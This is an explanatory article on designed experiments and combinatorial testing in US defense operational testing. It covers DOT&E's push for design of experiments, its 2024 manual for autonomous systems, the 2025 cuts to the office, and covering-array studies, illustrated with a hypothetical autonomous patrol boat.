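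That test also had combinations that could not occur, since the old jammer fitted only one of the two aircraft types. A standard factorial would include them. In an *optimal design*, planners list the possible runs, state which effects they want to estimate and fix the number of runs, and a computer searches for the best set. The common D-optimal version writes each run as a row of a matrix X, with a column for each effect, and chooses the rows that maximize the determinant of XᵀX. This minimizes the joint uncertainty of the estimates. The chosen runs may not reveal an interaction that planners left off the list, because the search considers only the listed effects.

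The Army's Mobile Gun System, an armored vehicle with a large gun, went through 16 operational test missions. Early deployment of the vehicle had disrupted the original test plan. Four factors (mission type, terrain, threat level and daylight) gave 72 possible combinations. DOT&E later found that, at 80 percent confidence, the missions as run had between 0 and 53 percent power to detect a factor's effect, depending on the factor. An optimal choice of 16 missions would have had between 37 and 72 percent power.

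When testers cannot control the important factors at all, they cannot run a designed experiment, but they can still record the conditions and look for patterns afterwards. DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques* calls this observational analysis. Analysts did this with 392 firings of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, which succeeded in an estimated 83 percent of firings at ordinary temperatures and 64 percent in the cold. But nobody had assigned temperatures to shells by design, so something else about the cold firings may have caused the difference. Results from the patrol boat in natural fog would have the same weakness.

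Testers can also commit the budget in stages. They might start with a fraction of the runs, drop factors that seem unimportant and use the remaining runs to separate aliased effects or check a surprising result. Early runs also provide an estimate of σ, without which any power calculation is a guess. The program for a handheld chemical detector collected about 10,000 data points in its second round of designed tests. The evaluators used what they learned about the scatter in those results to reach similar conclusions in the third round with fewer than 1,000.

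### A missile seeker and a helicopter

The Air Force used a designed test to check new software for the Maverick missile, whose camera locks on to a target by its contrast with the background. A-10 aircraft carried the missiles without firing them, so each run required only a pass over the target. The factors were old or new software, a stationary or moving target, and three attack angles. The test ran each of the 12 combinations four times, which gave 92 percent power to detect a one-standard-deviation difference between the software versions at 5 percent significance.

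The new software locked on from farther away. Software version and target motion also interacted. The old software needed more attempts to lock on to stationary targets, while the new version worked well on both stationary and moving ones. A test with only moving targets would have missed much of the improvement.

The Army's operational test of the Apache Block III attack helicopter used four factors with two levels each: new or older model, with or without drone support, day or night, and attack or reconnaissance. Evaluators scored each mission from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success). The Army planned 32 missions, two for each combination, but flew 28. Two combinations had no missions and another had four.

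The two helicopters had almost the same average score, and the type of mission made no visible difference. Night missions did somewhat better than day missions, but the difference was not significant even at 80 percent confidence. Drone support had a significant effect at that level. Five of the 15 missions with a drone were complete failures, compared with none of the 13 without one. Crews sometimes found the drone distracting, and its video often contained little useful information.

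The four factors together explained only 20 percent of the variation in scores. The remaining variation had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the five-point scale, so the comparison between helicopters had a standard error of nearly 0.6. The Army could not rule out that either model was better by half a point. DOT&E still judged the new helicopter potentially superior, partly because of two missions at 3,000 to 4,000 feet. In one, the new model hovered behind low terrain and hit six targets without being seen. In the other, the old model had to keep moving near full power and never got within range. This is a plausible reason to think the new model is better, but two missions are weak evidence by the experiment's standards.

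Analysts concluded that the crews' understanding of the situation mattered most, but the design had not included it as a factor. They proposed a follow-up test that would vary the quality of the crews' information, how early it arrived and the number of threats. Results from testing an autonomous boat may vary less because there are no pilots of differing skill, but the test's designers can just as easily leave out the most important factor.

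### Rare failures and untested conditions

A well-designed live test gives the average effect of each factor within the tested region, with error bars. It gives much less information about rare failures. If the boat completes all 16 runs without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a collision. The Mobile Gun System breached a concrete wall in all eight attempts, but the lower end of the error bar for its success rate was still only 75 percent.

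A two-level design also cannot show what happens between the levels. If the boat passes at 300 meters in clear air and 100 in fog, a straight line predicts 200 in mist, but none of the 16 runs tests that prediction. Testers can add runs at a middle level to check for a curve. For this reason, planners chose a design with five levels of range to measure how a cargo ship's magnetic and acoustic signatures might set off mines. A handful of levels is enough for a response that changes gradually. But a design with five levels can still miss a failure confined to a narrow band of visibility, like the earlier example at 400 meters, and such abrupt changes are a particular worry with neural networks.

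Predictions for conditions beyond the tested levels are riskier still. Users needed the handheld chemical detector to work from −32°C to 49°C, but the test chamber could not go below 5°C. The fitted equation can predict an alarm time at −20°C, but no chamber test supports that prediction.

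## The record of the Pentagon testing office's push for designed experiments

DOT&E collected the missile, radar and helicopter examples as teaching material for a campaign to change how the armed services plan operational tests. The office had strong leverage because it could approve or reject test plans. It explained in detail in its memos what it wanted and where the services fell short, but there is much less evidence on whether the tests improved.

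### From outside criticism to a condition of approval

In 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that defense testers were not taking full advantage of modern statistics. It recommended that the services' test agencies use experimental design more and attach a confidence interval to every performance estimate from an operational test. Before 2010, testers had no guidance or requirement to use statistical methods, according to *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (Warner, 2013), written by the testing office's own science advisor.

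The test agencies had endorsed the idea a year earlier. In February 2009 their technical staff met with the testing office and two specialists from NIST, and the agencies' commanders then signed a short agreement, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation*. They agreed to give designed experiments serious consideration in every test program. They also cautioned that designed experiments would not necessarily reduce the resources a test needs, and that each agency would have to employ people who knew the methods well.

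The agencies continued to disagree about how to apply the agreement. J. Michael Gilmore, who became director of the testing office in September 2009, settled part of the argument by stating what he would look for when he decided whether to approve a plan. His October 2010 memo, DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010), lists five elements, shown here with illustrations for the patrol boat:

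| What Gilmore wanted in a test plan | Patrol boat example |
|---|---|
| A goal that concerns the whole mission under realistic conditions | Find out how well the boat patrols busy water without endangering other vessels |
| Responses that testers can measure and that matter to the mission | Closest distance in meters; time taken to reach a suspicious vessel |
| The factors that affect those responses, with broad coverage of their levels | Sea state, visibility, traffic, satellite navigation |
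| A method for varying the factors across developmental and operational testing | Screen many factors in the contractor's trials, then concentrate on the important ones with sailors in charge |
| Power and confidence, for responses where they make sense | A 52 percent chance of detecting a 60-meter effect with 16 runs |

Gilmore wrote that he did not want a "cookbook", because every program involves different tradeoffs. He expected operators and engineers to choose the questions, factors and levels at the start of planning. Statisticians would then calculate how many runs those choices required, so decision-makers could see how much risk they accepted by paying for fewer.

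The office followed the memo with a guidebook in February 2011 and regular training for its own staff. It and another Pentagon office funded a research group of four universities. In January 2012 the Pentagon's developmental testers began a seven-year plan of their own and set up a center of statistical experts, which started with 20 programs.

### Faults in the Navy's plans

By 2013 every service test agency was using designed experiments to some degree, but Gilmore thought the Navy's agency was missing their purpose. In a June memo to its commander, DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), he wrote that most of the agency's test plans were meant only to verify that systems met their written requirements. He wanted the tests to measure how performance changed across the whole operational envelope, including conditions the requirements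 didn't cover.

The Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, which ships fire at incoming missiles, illustrates the difference. The draft plan focused on single targets because the requirement did, although the Navy also uses the missile against raids of two or more. For an amphibious ship, the planners intended to record the direction each attacking missile came from instead of setting it in advance. The direction could affect the result because the ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically. The testers could easily have set it, since they steered the targets by remote control.

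In tests of a guided rocket, every low-altitude shot was at short range and every high-altitude shot was at long range, so analysts could not tell whether altitude or range caused differences in performance. Gilmore accepted that ocean conditions and range limits sometimes make this mixing unavoidable, but he had seen it in tests where the planners could easily have avoided it.

Gilmore's other main complaint was that the Navy's planners usually chose a number of runs large enough only to compare one overall average with the requirement. In the earlier made-up figures, the patrol boat's four closest distances average about 298 meters, well above the 200 meters the navy wants, even though the boat passes at 90 meters in fog with navigation jammed. A test sized to check the average may be far too small to reveal the problem in that combination of conditions. Gilmore made an exception for equipment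 such as body armor, which must be shown to meet its threshold before anyone relies on it.

### Where the runs go

A month later Gilmore wrote to all the service test agencies. In DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), he argued that reviewers should judge a design by where it places its runs as well as by its power.

Suppose the boat's testers make eight runs in clear air with navigation working and eight in fog with navigation jammed. A power calculation for the overall average uses only the number of runs and the scatter, so it gives the same result for this plan as for the 16-run factorial. But only the factorial can separate the effects of fog and jamming.

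Less extreme imbalances also reduce power. Suppose 14 of the 16 runs pair fog with jamming or clear air with working navigation, and only two do not. The correlation between the two factors is then 0.75. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the *variance inflation factor*, which for two correlated factors is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Here it is 1/(1 − 0.75²), or about 2.3, so the variance of each estimated effect is 2.3 times as large as in a balanced design. The standard error rises from 30 to 45 meters, and the power to detect a 60-meter effect falls from 52 to 26 percent. The office's guideline is to keep the inflation factor below five, and ideally at one, so a plan can meet the guideline and still lose half its power.

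The office also recommended checking how precisely the fitted model would predict performance at each point in the envelope. A plan may give precise predictions near the middle and very imprecise ones in one corner, which matters if the boat must operate under those conditions.

Some testers had objected that power calculations depend on how much the results will vary, which nobody knows before the test. Gilmore replied that planners can estimate this from older systems, simulations, engineering judgment and earlier phases of the same program. Such an estimate is reasonable for a new missile with many predecessors but harder to make for the first autonomous boat of its kind, where early trials would have to supply most of the information.

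The office took two other positions in the July memo that matter for autonomy. It expected models with main effects and two-factor interactions to describe major changes in performance adequately, on the principle that a few simple effects dominate most systems. It also judged covering arrays unsuitable for describing performance across the envelope, because they have little power to detect differences between conditions. It considered them useful mainly for software, where the same input always gives the same result and a single run is enough to expose a fault. An autonomous boat doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it runs on software but waves, sensor noise and other vessels make its results vary from run to run.

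### Cost, realism and military judgment

Much of the resistance is recorded only in the office's replies. The clearest objection is in the Navy agency's manual, which Gilmore quoted in his June memo. The manual warned that adding unnecessary conditions can "exponentially grow the size of the test" and advised planners to reduce the number of factors.

That is true of full factorials, but Gilmore answered that other designs can include more factors without growing much. The patrol boat's testers could add a fifth factor, such as day or night, and still make only 16 runs, half of the 32 combinations. The standard error of each factor's effect would remain 30 meters. But each two-factor interaction would be aliased with a three-factor one, and estimating all of the main effects and two-factor interactions would leave no runs to measure the scatter.

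Gilmore also warned that removing a test condition saves less than it seems to. If the testers dropped fog and its eight runs, they would also lose half of their information about jamming, and the standard error of the jamming estimate would rise to 42 meters. He therefore insisted that the number of runs for a maritime patrol aircraft stay the same even if planners removed one of its many test environments.

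Studies for the office found that good designs sometimes call for less testing and sometimes for more. For an air-to-ground missile with 1,080 possible targeting conditions, analysts designed a test with 68 shots. For the patrol aircraft, they found that the approved plan needed more torpedo events. The Navy could get them at no extra cost by sharing resources with a torpedo program.

Realism is a harder problem. Many operational tests take place within military exercises, and the most realistic exercises are "free play", where the opposing side chooses its own moves. In *Rigor and Objectivity in T&E* (2011), Gilmore listed testing within exercises among the worst practices he had seen, because testers lose control of the conditions. In one exercise, the testers of a Marine Corps air command system collected no data on one of its primary missions. But full control makes a test less realistic.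 If an opposing skipper turns only at scripted times, the test reveals little about how the patrol boat performs against someone trying to outwit it.

Testers can compromise by fixing the circumstances of each run and letting the people in it act freely, as the Army did in its Apache test. For the patrol boat, testers could set the number of opposing boats and the state of satellite navigation, then let the skippers choose how to approach. The skippers' decisions would make the results vary more, so the test would need more runs to detect the same effect. Gilmore acknowledged that safety rules and cost impose further limits.

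Another concern was that statistics might displace military judgment. Gilmore wrote in the July 2013 memo that he began each review with the choice of responses, factors, levels and statistical model. These choices, which he put ahead of statistical power, are hard to quantify and depend on operational and engineering expertise.

Tests of two chemical detectors show that high predicted power does not guarantee informative results. The test designs for an Army-led detector and a Navy detector both had high predicted power, approaching 90 percent for some factors. The Army-led test showed in detail how performance varied with temperature, humidity and concentration. The Navy test yielded only simple detection rates, because its planners had treated some continuous factors as separate categories and had tested different chemical agents over different ranges of temperature and humidity.

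Warner worried about the opposite imbalance, finding that the test agencies had plenty of service experience but too little analytical skill. In September 2012 the Navy's agency was responsible for 244 programs on the oversight list but had no civilian with a doctorate or with a degree in mathematics or statistics. It used contractors to fill the gap. The Army's operational testers included 53 civilians with mathematics or statistics degrees.

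### Whether the campaign improved tests

By July 2013 the agencies had changed their procedures. The Air Force's agency had been using experimental design for years, the Navy's had set up a group to review designs, and the Army's had set up a support cell with a list of ten planning products. Warner reported that test plans had improved as a result but gave no measurements.

She also described two weaknesses that arose after the planning stage. Some well-designed tests did not take place under the planned conditions. In others the testers followed the design, but the analysts reported a single average across all conditions, which discards most of what the design was meant to reveal. *Taking the Next Step*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, similarly reports great progress in applying the methods but incomplete use of the available tools.

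Warner's report includes more than 20 case studies, some with large savings. A designed approach cut planned testing of the F-15 upgrade by about 10 percent, and analysts calculated that it could have cut the runs in the Navy radar test by a factor of ten. The radar figure, like several others, comes from reworking an old test on paper, and nobody ran the smaller test to check whether it would have found the same problems. The office also chose the cases, so they show that the methods can work but not how often they do.

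The office did count results for another of Gilmore's initiatives, on reliability. It reviewed 257 programs and found that 90 percent of those with plans written since June 2008 intended to collect and report reliability data, compared with 69 percent of those with earlier plans. No comparable before-and-after figures for designed experiments seem to have been published. A useful study could sample operational tests from before and after 2010 and calculate the statistical power of each as actually run, which analysts have already done for the Mobile Gun System. A harder study would compare how many serious faults troops later found in the weapons tested in each period.

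DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, still advocates designed experiments as a way to get the most information from limited resources.

### The 2024 manual for autonomous systems

In December 2024 DOT&E issued a new instruction and five manuals, which it described as the culmination of a multi-year effort. One of the manuals, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. It adds ideas from software testing and machine learning to those in the general instruction.

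The Department of Defense says in the manual that testing should draw on the latest science and gives three examples, all from software engineering. *Combinatorial testing* systematically tries combinations of inputs, usually with covering arrays. *Differential testing* gives the same input to similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Testers might run the old and new versions of the patrol boat's steering software through the same encounter. If one version turned left and the other right, they would investigate, but they would miss a mistake that both versions share. *Fuzz testing* feeds the software random and unexpected inputs, such as a radar contact moving at 900 knots, to see whether it fails.

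These are examples, not requirements, so a program can comply without using any of them. The manual is also in tension with the office's July 2013 memo, which reserved combinatorial tests mainly for systems that always respond to an input in the same way. The manual describes AI models as often "complex and stochastic", meaning that chance affects their results. Suppose the boat fails in three out of ten encounters that combine fog and jamming. A single run of that combination has a 70 percent chance of missing the fault. Testers would have to repeat runs or rely on other methods, but the manual gives no rule for how many repeats are needed.

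The manual also requires testers to define what makes a test adequate, and it suggests two kinds of measure. One is the diversity of the test data, judged by how similar they are to the data used to train the model. If the boat's camera system learned from pictures of one harbor, testing it on more pictures of that harbor would probably overstate how well it works. But difference alone is not enough, because the navy would learn little from testing the system on pictures of a desert.

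The other measure is whether the test data contain the same combinations of features as the operational environment. A set of recordings might include plenty of fog and plenty of jamming but never both at once. Counting each condition separately would not reveal that the recordings lack the combination behind the boat's 90-meter pass. The manual sets no minimum score for either measure and leaves each program to choose its own criteria.

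The manual leaves out reinforcement learning, so if the patrol boat's steering software had learned by trial and reward, testers would have only the general instruction to guide them. The manual also excludes generative AI, yet it tells planners to account for hallucinations, which people associate mainly with such systems, and to describe the behavior of systems that continue to learn.

The manual was still in force in July 2026. The official list *DoW Manuals & Publications*, from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), showed it that month with its original date and no changes. But the testing office promised in its fiscal 2025 report to "reexamine and overhaul" its policy, guidance and manuals, and it was under outside pressure to do so.

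The pressure came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of leading companies in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). GAO checked whether the policies called for involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, getting regular feedback from users, and using digital twins, which are simulations that engineers keep matched to a real product. Policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices.

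GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five, and the Navy rejected one about user feedback. All 13 remained open in March 2026. At that time, the Pentagon planned to revise its department-wide test policies by the end of the year, which could change the rules for testing autonomous systems. The audit did not assess designed experiments, so it provides no evidence on Gilmore's campaign.

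### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the office through a two-page order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The order limited the office to 30 civilian posts, 15 military posts and one senior executive. It also ended all contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

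Hegseth's stated reason was efficiency. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The smaller office would concentrate on its legal duties, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made a broader argument for speed, as Scanlon reported: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that delaying a useful weapon to test it also endangers troops.

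The size of the cut to 30 civilians depends on the starting point. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official gave a total staff of 94, including 82 civilians, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The cut is 76 percent from the authorized posts and 63 percent from the official's count of civilians.

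Some posts had returned by January 2026, bringing the civilian total to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). The cyber group was almost back to its earlier size, with nine posts instead of ten, but the group that oversees naval programs had gone from 15 posts to six and then to eight, and the land group from 19 to four and then to five.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years in which it had stayed between 237 and 266. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them, so the staff cuts do not account for the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two before the order to almost six in June 2025, when posts were fewest. With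 45 posts, it was just under four.

GAO concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The staff who review individual programs told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These reviewers have an interest in the size of their office, but they also know which plans they no longer have time to read closely. Scanlon noted that the audit identified a risk, not a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

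The end of contractor support affected the use of statistics more directly. The Institute for Defense Analyses had produced many of the office's case studies and much of its training, and it managed the central collection of test data. When work on its contract stopped, the office's reviewers had trouble accessing those data for about two months. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it raised several questions, including whether the Pentagon should have its own data repository.

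Another of its questions concerned the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and urgent purchases. Only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. The office's reviewers feared that the services might use the route to avoid some testing requirements. Gilmore could insist on good test designs because he could refuse to approve a test plan, but the office has no such power over programs that are not on its list. A navy that bought its patrol boat this way could still design the test well, but it might not have to convince the testing office that it had.

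Critics in Congress want the cuts reversed. In a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees asked for the analysis behind the order and its savings estimate. They wrote that the Pentagon had provided no justification as of May 2026. They also cited a provision in the fiscal 2026 defense law that requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, including for outside research centers. In June 2026 the office was still analyzing how many people its workload required.

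## Fault studies and tests that cover combinations of conditions

Software testers usually care more about finding faults than about estimating average effects. A fault may appear only when certain conditions occur together, and then appear every time they do. If the patrol boat's steering software crashes whenever fog coincides with jamming, one run with both will expose the fault. Nobody knows beforehand which combination will cause a failure, so covering arrays include every combination of conditions up to a chosen size.

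### Nine tests instead of 81

A covering array of strength t is a table with one row per test and one column per factor. In any t of its columns, every possible combination of levels appears in at least one row. If four of the patrol boat's factors have three levels each, a full factorial takes 3⁴ = 81 tests, but these nine cover every pair:

| Test | Sea state | Visibility | Vessels nearby | Satellite navigation |
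|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm | clear | one | working |
| 2 | calm | mist | a few | intermittent |
| 3 | calm | fog | many | jammed |
| 4 | moderate | clear | a few | jammed |
| 5 | moderate | mist | many | working |
| 6 | moderate | fog | one | intermittent |
| 7 | rough | clear | many | intermittent |
| 8 | rough | mist | one | jammed |
| 9 | rough | fog | a few | working |

The visibility and navigation columns, for example, contain all nine pairings of their levels, including fog with jamming in test 3. The four factors form six pairs, each with nine pairings of levels, for a total of 54. Each test covers six pairings, so covering all 54 takes at least nine tests.

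The same nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. None of them combines fog, jamming and rough water, so they would miss a failure that occurs only when all three coincide. An array of strength 3 for the same factors would include that combination but would require 27 tests.

### How arrays are built and how large they get

Computer programs build most covering arrays by making the best available choice at each step. *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* (Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that adds one factor at a time. For the patrol boat, the program would start with all nine pairings of sea state and visibility. It would then add a column for vessels nearby, choosing for each row the level that covers the most new pairs. It would add rows for any pairs still missing, leaving blank any entry that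 didn't matter yet, and then repeat the process for satellite navigation. Other programs add whole tests one at a time, choosing each to cover as many missing combinations as possible.

Neither approach guarantees the smallest array. NIST notes that the smallest possible size is known in general only for pairs of two-level factors. It gives an array of nine tests that covers all triples of four two-level factors, although eight tests are enough. The half fraction of the boat's 16-run factorial covers them in eight.

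How array sizes grow can also be worked out by adding tests one at a time. Twenty factors with four levels each form 190 pairs with 16 combinations per pair, or 3,040 combinations, and 1,140 triples with 64 combinations per triple, or 72,960. A random test has a 1 in 64 chance of containing any particular three-way combination, so on average it covers 1/64 of those still missing. The best available test must cover at least that share. If that test is chosen each time, at most 72,960 × (63/64)ᴺ combinations are missing after N tests. This number falls below one when N reaches 712, so no combinations are then missing. The same calculation for pairs gives 125 tests.

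For k factors with v levels each, this bound is about vᵗ times the logarithm of the number of combinations. That number grows as a power of k, so its logarithm grows in proportion to log k, and the array size grows roughly as vᵗ log k.

Actual arrays can be much smaller than the bound. Forbes and colleagues' program covered all pairs among 100 four-level factors with 53 tests in 0.6 seconds, and another method needed 51 tests but took 24.9 seconds. Deleting 80 columns from the 51-test array leaves an array for 20 factors, so 51 tests can cover all 3,040 pairs of settings, even though the 20 factors have 1.1 trillion possible combinations. At four encounters a day, the patrol boat could run the tests in 13 days.

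Higher strengths take many more tests. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists array sizes for strength 4 and six levels per factor:

| Factors | Tests |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,628 |
| 10 | 3,713 |
| 20 | 6,015 |
| 39 | 8,455 |

Each doubling of the number of factors adds a little over 2,000 tests, whereas going from 10 to 20 factors multiplies a full factorial by about 60 million. Adding levels increases the number of tests more than adding factors does. An array of strength 4 needs at least 256 tests with four levels per factor, 1,296 with six and 10,000 with ten. The 6,015 tests would take the patrol boat four years at sea, so arrays of this size are practical only in simulation.

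Some combinations cannot occur, or are too dangerous to run. Suppose the range's safety officer forbids tests with many vessels in rough water, which rules out test 7. Deleting that test would also remove five permitted pairs of conditions, such as rough water with clear air. No permitted test contains all five, so the testers need two replacements: one in rough water with few vessels and one in calm water with many, both in clear air with intermittent navigation. Array-building programs can apply such rules as they choose each row. Finding the smallest array that obeys the rules is still a research problem, which *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) addresses.

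A test program may also run out of time before it finishes the list. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers often prioritize the tests when they can run only some of them. Starting with the tests that cover the most new pairs leaves as few pairs as possible untested if testing stops early.

### Finding a fault and estimating an effect

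The nine boat tests are also a fraction of a full factorial, because each pairing appears exactly once. Statisticians call such a balanced table an orthogonal array. An orthogonal array of a given size does not always exist, while a covering array always does and is never larger (NIST, 2016). For 20 four-level factors, the smallest orthogonal array for pairs has 64 runs, compared with 51 or fewer for a covering array.

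The nine tests would still make a poor experiment. If σ is 60 meters, the difference between the averages of the three foggy runs and the three clear ones has a standard error of 49 meters, so a real 60-meter effect could easily go unnoticed. Estimating the overall average and the effects of four three-level factors uses all nine results, leaving none to measure the scatter. Analysts also could not separate interactions from the factors' own effects.

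Suppose the boat passes at 90 meters in test 3 and at more than 300 meters in all the others. The array has revealed a problem, as intended, but test 3 contains six pairs that appear in no other test, so the cause could be fog with jamming, many vessels with fog, or any of the other four. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, describe the usual next step, which is to list the combinations that appear in failing tests but in no passing test, then run new tests to determine which one causes the failure. This method assumes that the system always responds in the same way to the same conditions. If the boat fails in only three out of ten encounters with fog and jamming, one passing test does not rule out that pair.

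A designed experiment such as the 16-run factorial estimates how much fog reduces clearance in meters, with error bars, and how much larger the reduction is under jamming. But it varies only four factors at two levels each. A covering array with the same number of runs could include every pair of settings among many more factors, though it wouldn't show how much any of them matters. The Pentagon's testing office raised this objection to covering arrays in 2013, and it is sound when the aim is to describe performance. A program with a new boat would have reason to use large covering arrays in simulation to look for faults and a smaller designed experiment at sea to measure performance.

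### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

A covering array of strength 2 is useful only if many faults need no more than two conditions to appear. The main evidence comes from studies in which NIST and NASA staff examined recorded software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions that had to occur together to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

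One sample came from 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had reports detailed enough to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of those flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. A second sample came from bug reports on early releases of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. One or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of those failures, and none needed more than six. Some reports did not make clear which conditions were essential, so the researchers included doubtful ones in the count, which may have made some totals too high.

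The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a NASA system, still in development, that gathers and stores scientific data. Across all the software they reviewed, Kuhn and colleagues found that no failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Some famous failures needed only one. For example, the warship USS Yorktown lost its network after someone entered a zero in a database field, and the crew could not use the ship.

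They also cite an earlier study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which could run the spacecraft without human intervention. Testing all pairs of inputs detected over 80 percent of the planner's correctness and convergence bugs, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Pairwise testing performed much worse here than the medical recalls suggest it would.

NIST calls the general pattern the "interaction rule". Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect. Arrays also catch some faults that involve more conditions than they are designed to cover, because each test contains many larger combinations. In *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report a set of five-way tests that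 caught every planted fault in a program, including some that needed nine conditions.

The records probably understate how many complex faults exist. If a failure needs eight factors at particular levels, and each factor has four equally likely levels, it will occur about once in 65,536 uses. Few users would see it, and fewer could report all eight conditions. More than two-thirds of the medical recalls also lacked enough detail to be included, and those might have been the more complicated cases.

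It is also unclear whether the rule applies to autonomous systems. In the conference slides *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn (2023) showed similar curves for several more kinds of software, again with no failure involving more than six factors. But he listed as an open research question whether this also holds for autonomous systems. NIST is more confident, and argues on its web page *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, that covering all five-way to seven-way combinations can give high assurance.

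Physical conditions are hard to count. The NIST page attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Kuhn's slides give two factors for what appears to be the same crash, in which a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky. A computer program has a definite list of inputs, but the number of conditions in a scene at sea depends on how finely people divide it.

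The closest direct evidence comes from simulated driving. The NIST page quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which covering arrays of strength 3 found every listed type of fault in automated driving systems. Random tests did not do so in every experiment, and neither did search-based tests, which use earlier results to choose new scenarios. Every method revealed some faulty behavior. These results are encouraging for driver assistance, but NIST develops combinatorial tools and chose the examples on its page to show their uses.

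### An experiment with planted bugs

In *Algorithmic Input Generation for More Effective Software Testing* (2022), Epifanovskaya, Meeson and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, planted bugs in a small software module, so they knew how many there were to find. The module is part of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. It has 12 inputs and one output, which is an advisory to climb, an advisory to descend, or neither.

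The team made 28 faulty copies of the module, each with one small change, such as a "greater than" sign turned into "less than". They divided each input into ranges and picked one value to represent each range, which gave between two and ten values per input. A separate mathematical model of the module supplied the correct output for every test. For comparison, the team also ran random tests in sets of the same sizes:

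| Strength | Tests | Bugs caught by covering array | Bugs caught by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 16 | 19 |
| 4 | 1,215 | 21 | 23 |
| 5 | 3,607 | 27 | 26 |
| 6 | 11,018 | 27 | 26 |

Tests that covered all pairs found only one bug in seven, far fewer than the medical recalls would suggest. In a 100-test array of this kind, five inputs led to an advisory to climb, none to an advisory to descend, and 95 to neither. The tests therefore hardly exercised the code that issues advisories.

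The one bug that no covering array caught was a changed threshold. The correct program checks whether the vertical separation between the aircraft is greater than 600, and the faulty one checks whether it is greater than 500. The two produce different results only for separations from 501 to 600, and the team had chosen 299, 300 and 601 as test values. Running all 460,800 combinations of the values chosen for all the inputs would still have missed the bug. The patrol boat that fails at a visibility of 400 meters, between two tested levels, has the same kind of fault.

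Random tests did nearly as well as the arrays, and better at strengths 3 and 4. Epifanovskaya and colleagues concluded that most of the arrays' success came from the number of tests. But the arrays had an advantage in finding one bug, which appeared only with a combination of six input values that occurs on average once in 7,200 random tests. A random set of about 11,000 tests has a 22 percent chance of missing that combination, while an array of strength 6 always includes it.

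The team then kept the array structure but drew a random value from each range. The 3,837 tests at strength 6 caught all 28 bugs. Three smaller arrays of strength 4, built this way from the same ranges, caught 23, 17 and 25 bugs, so the differences of one to three bugs between arrays and random tests in the table could easily be due to chance.

NIST researchers had earlier tested the same module and caught every planted bug at strength 5. Both experiments show that high-strength arrays find most simple coding errors in a small program. But the module always gives the same output for the same input and contains no neural network, so neither experiment shows how well arrays would find faults in a patrol boat's vision system.

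### Scoring tests that already exist

Few programs would discard years of established tests to start again with a covering array. *Combinatorial coverage* lets them score the tests they already have, by dividing the number of combinations that the tests contain by the number that are possible. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker illustrate this with four tests of four on/off inputs. Translated into patrol boat conditions, the tests are:

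| Run | Sea state | Visibility | Traffic | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm | clear | light | working |
| 2 | calm | fog | heavy | working |
| 3 | rough | clear | light | jammed |
| 4 | calm | fog | heavy | jammed |

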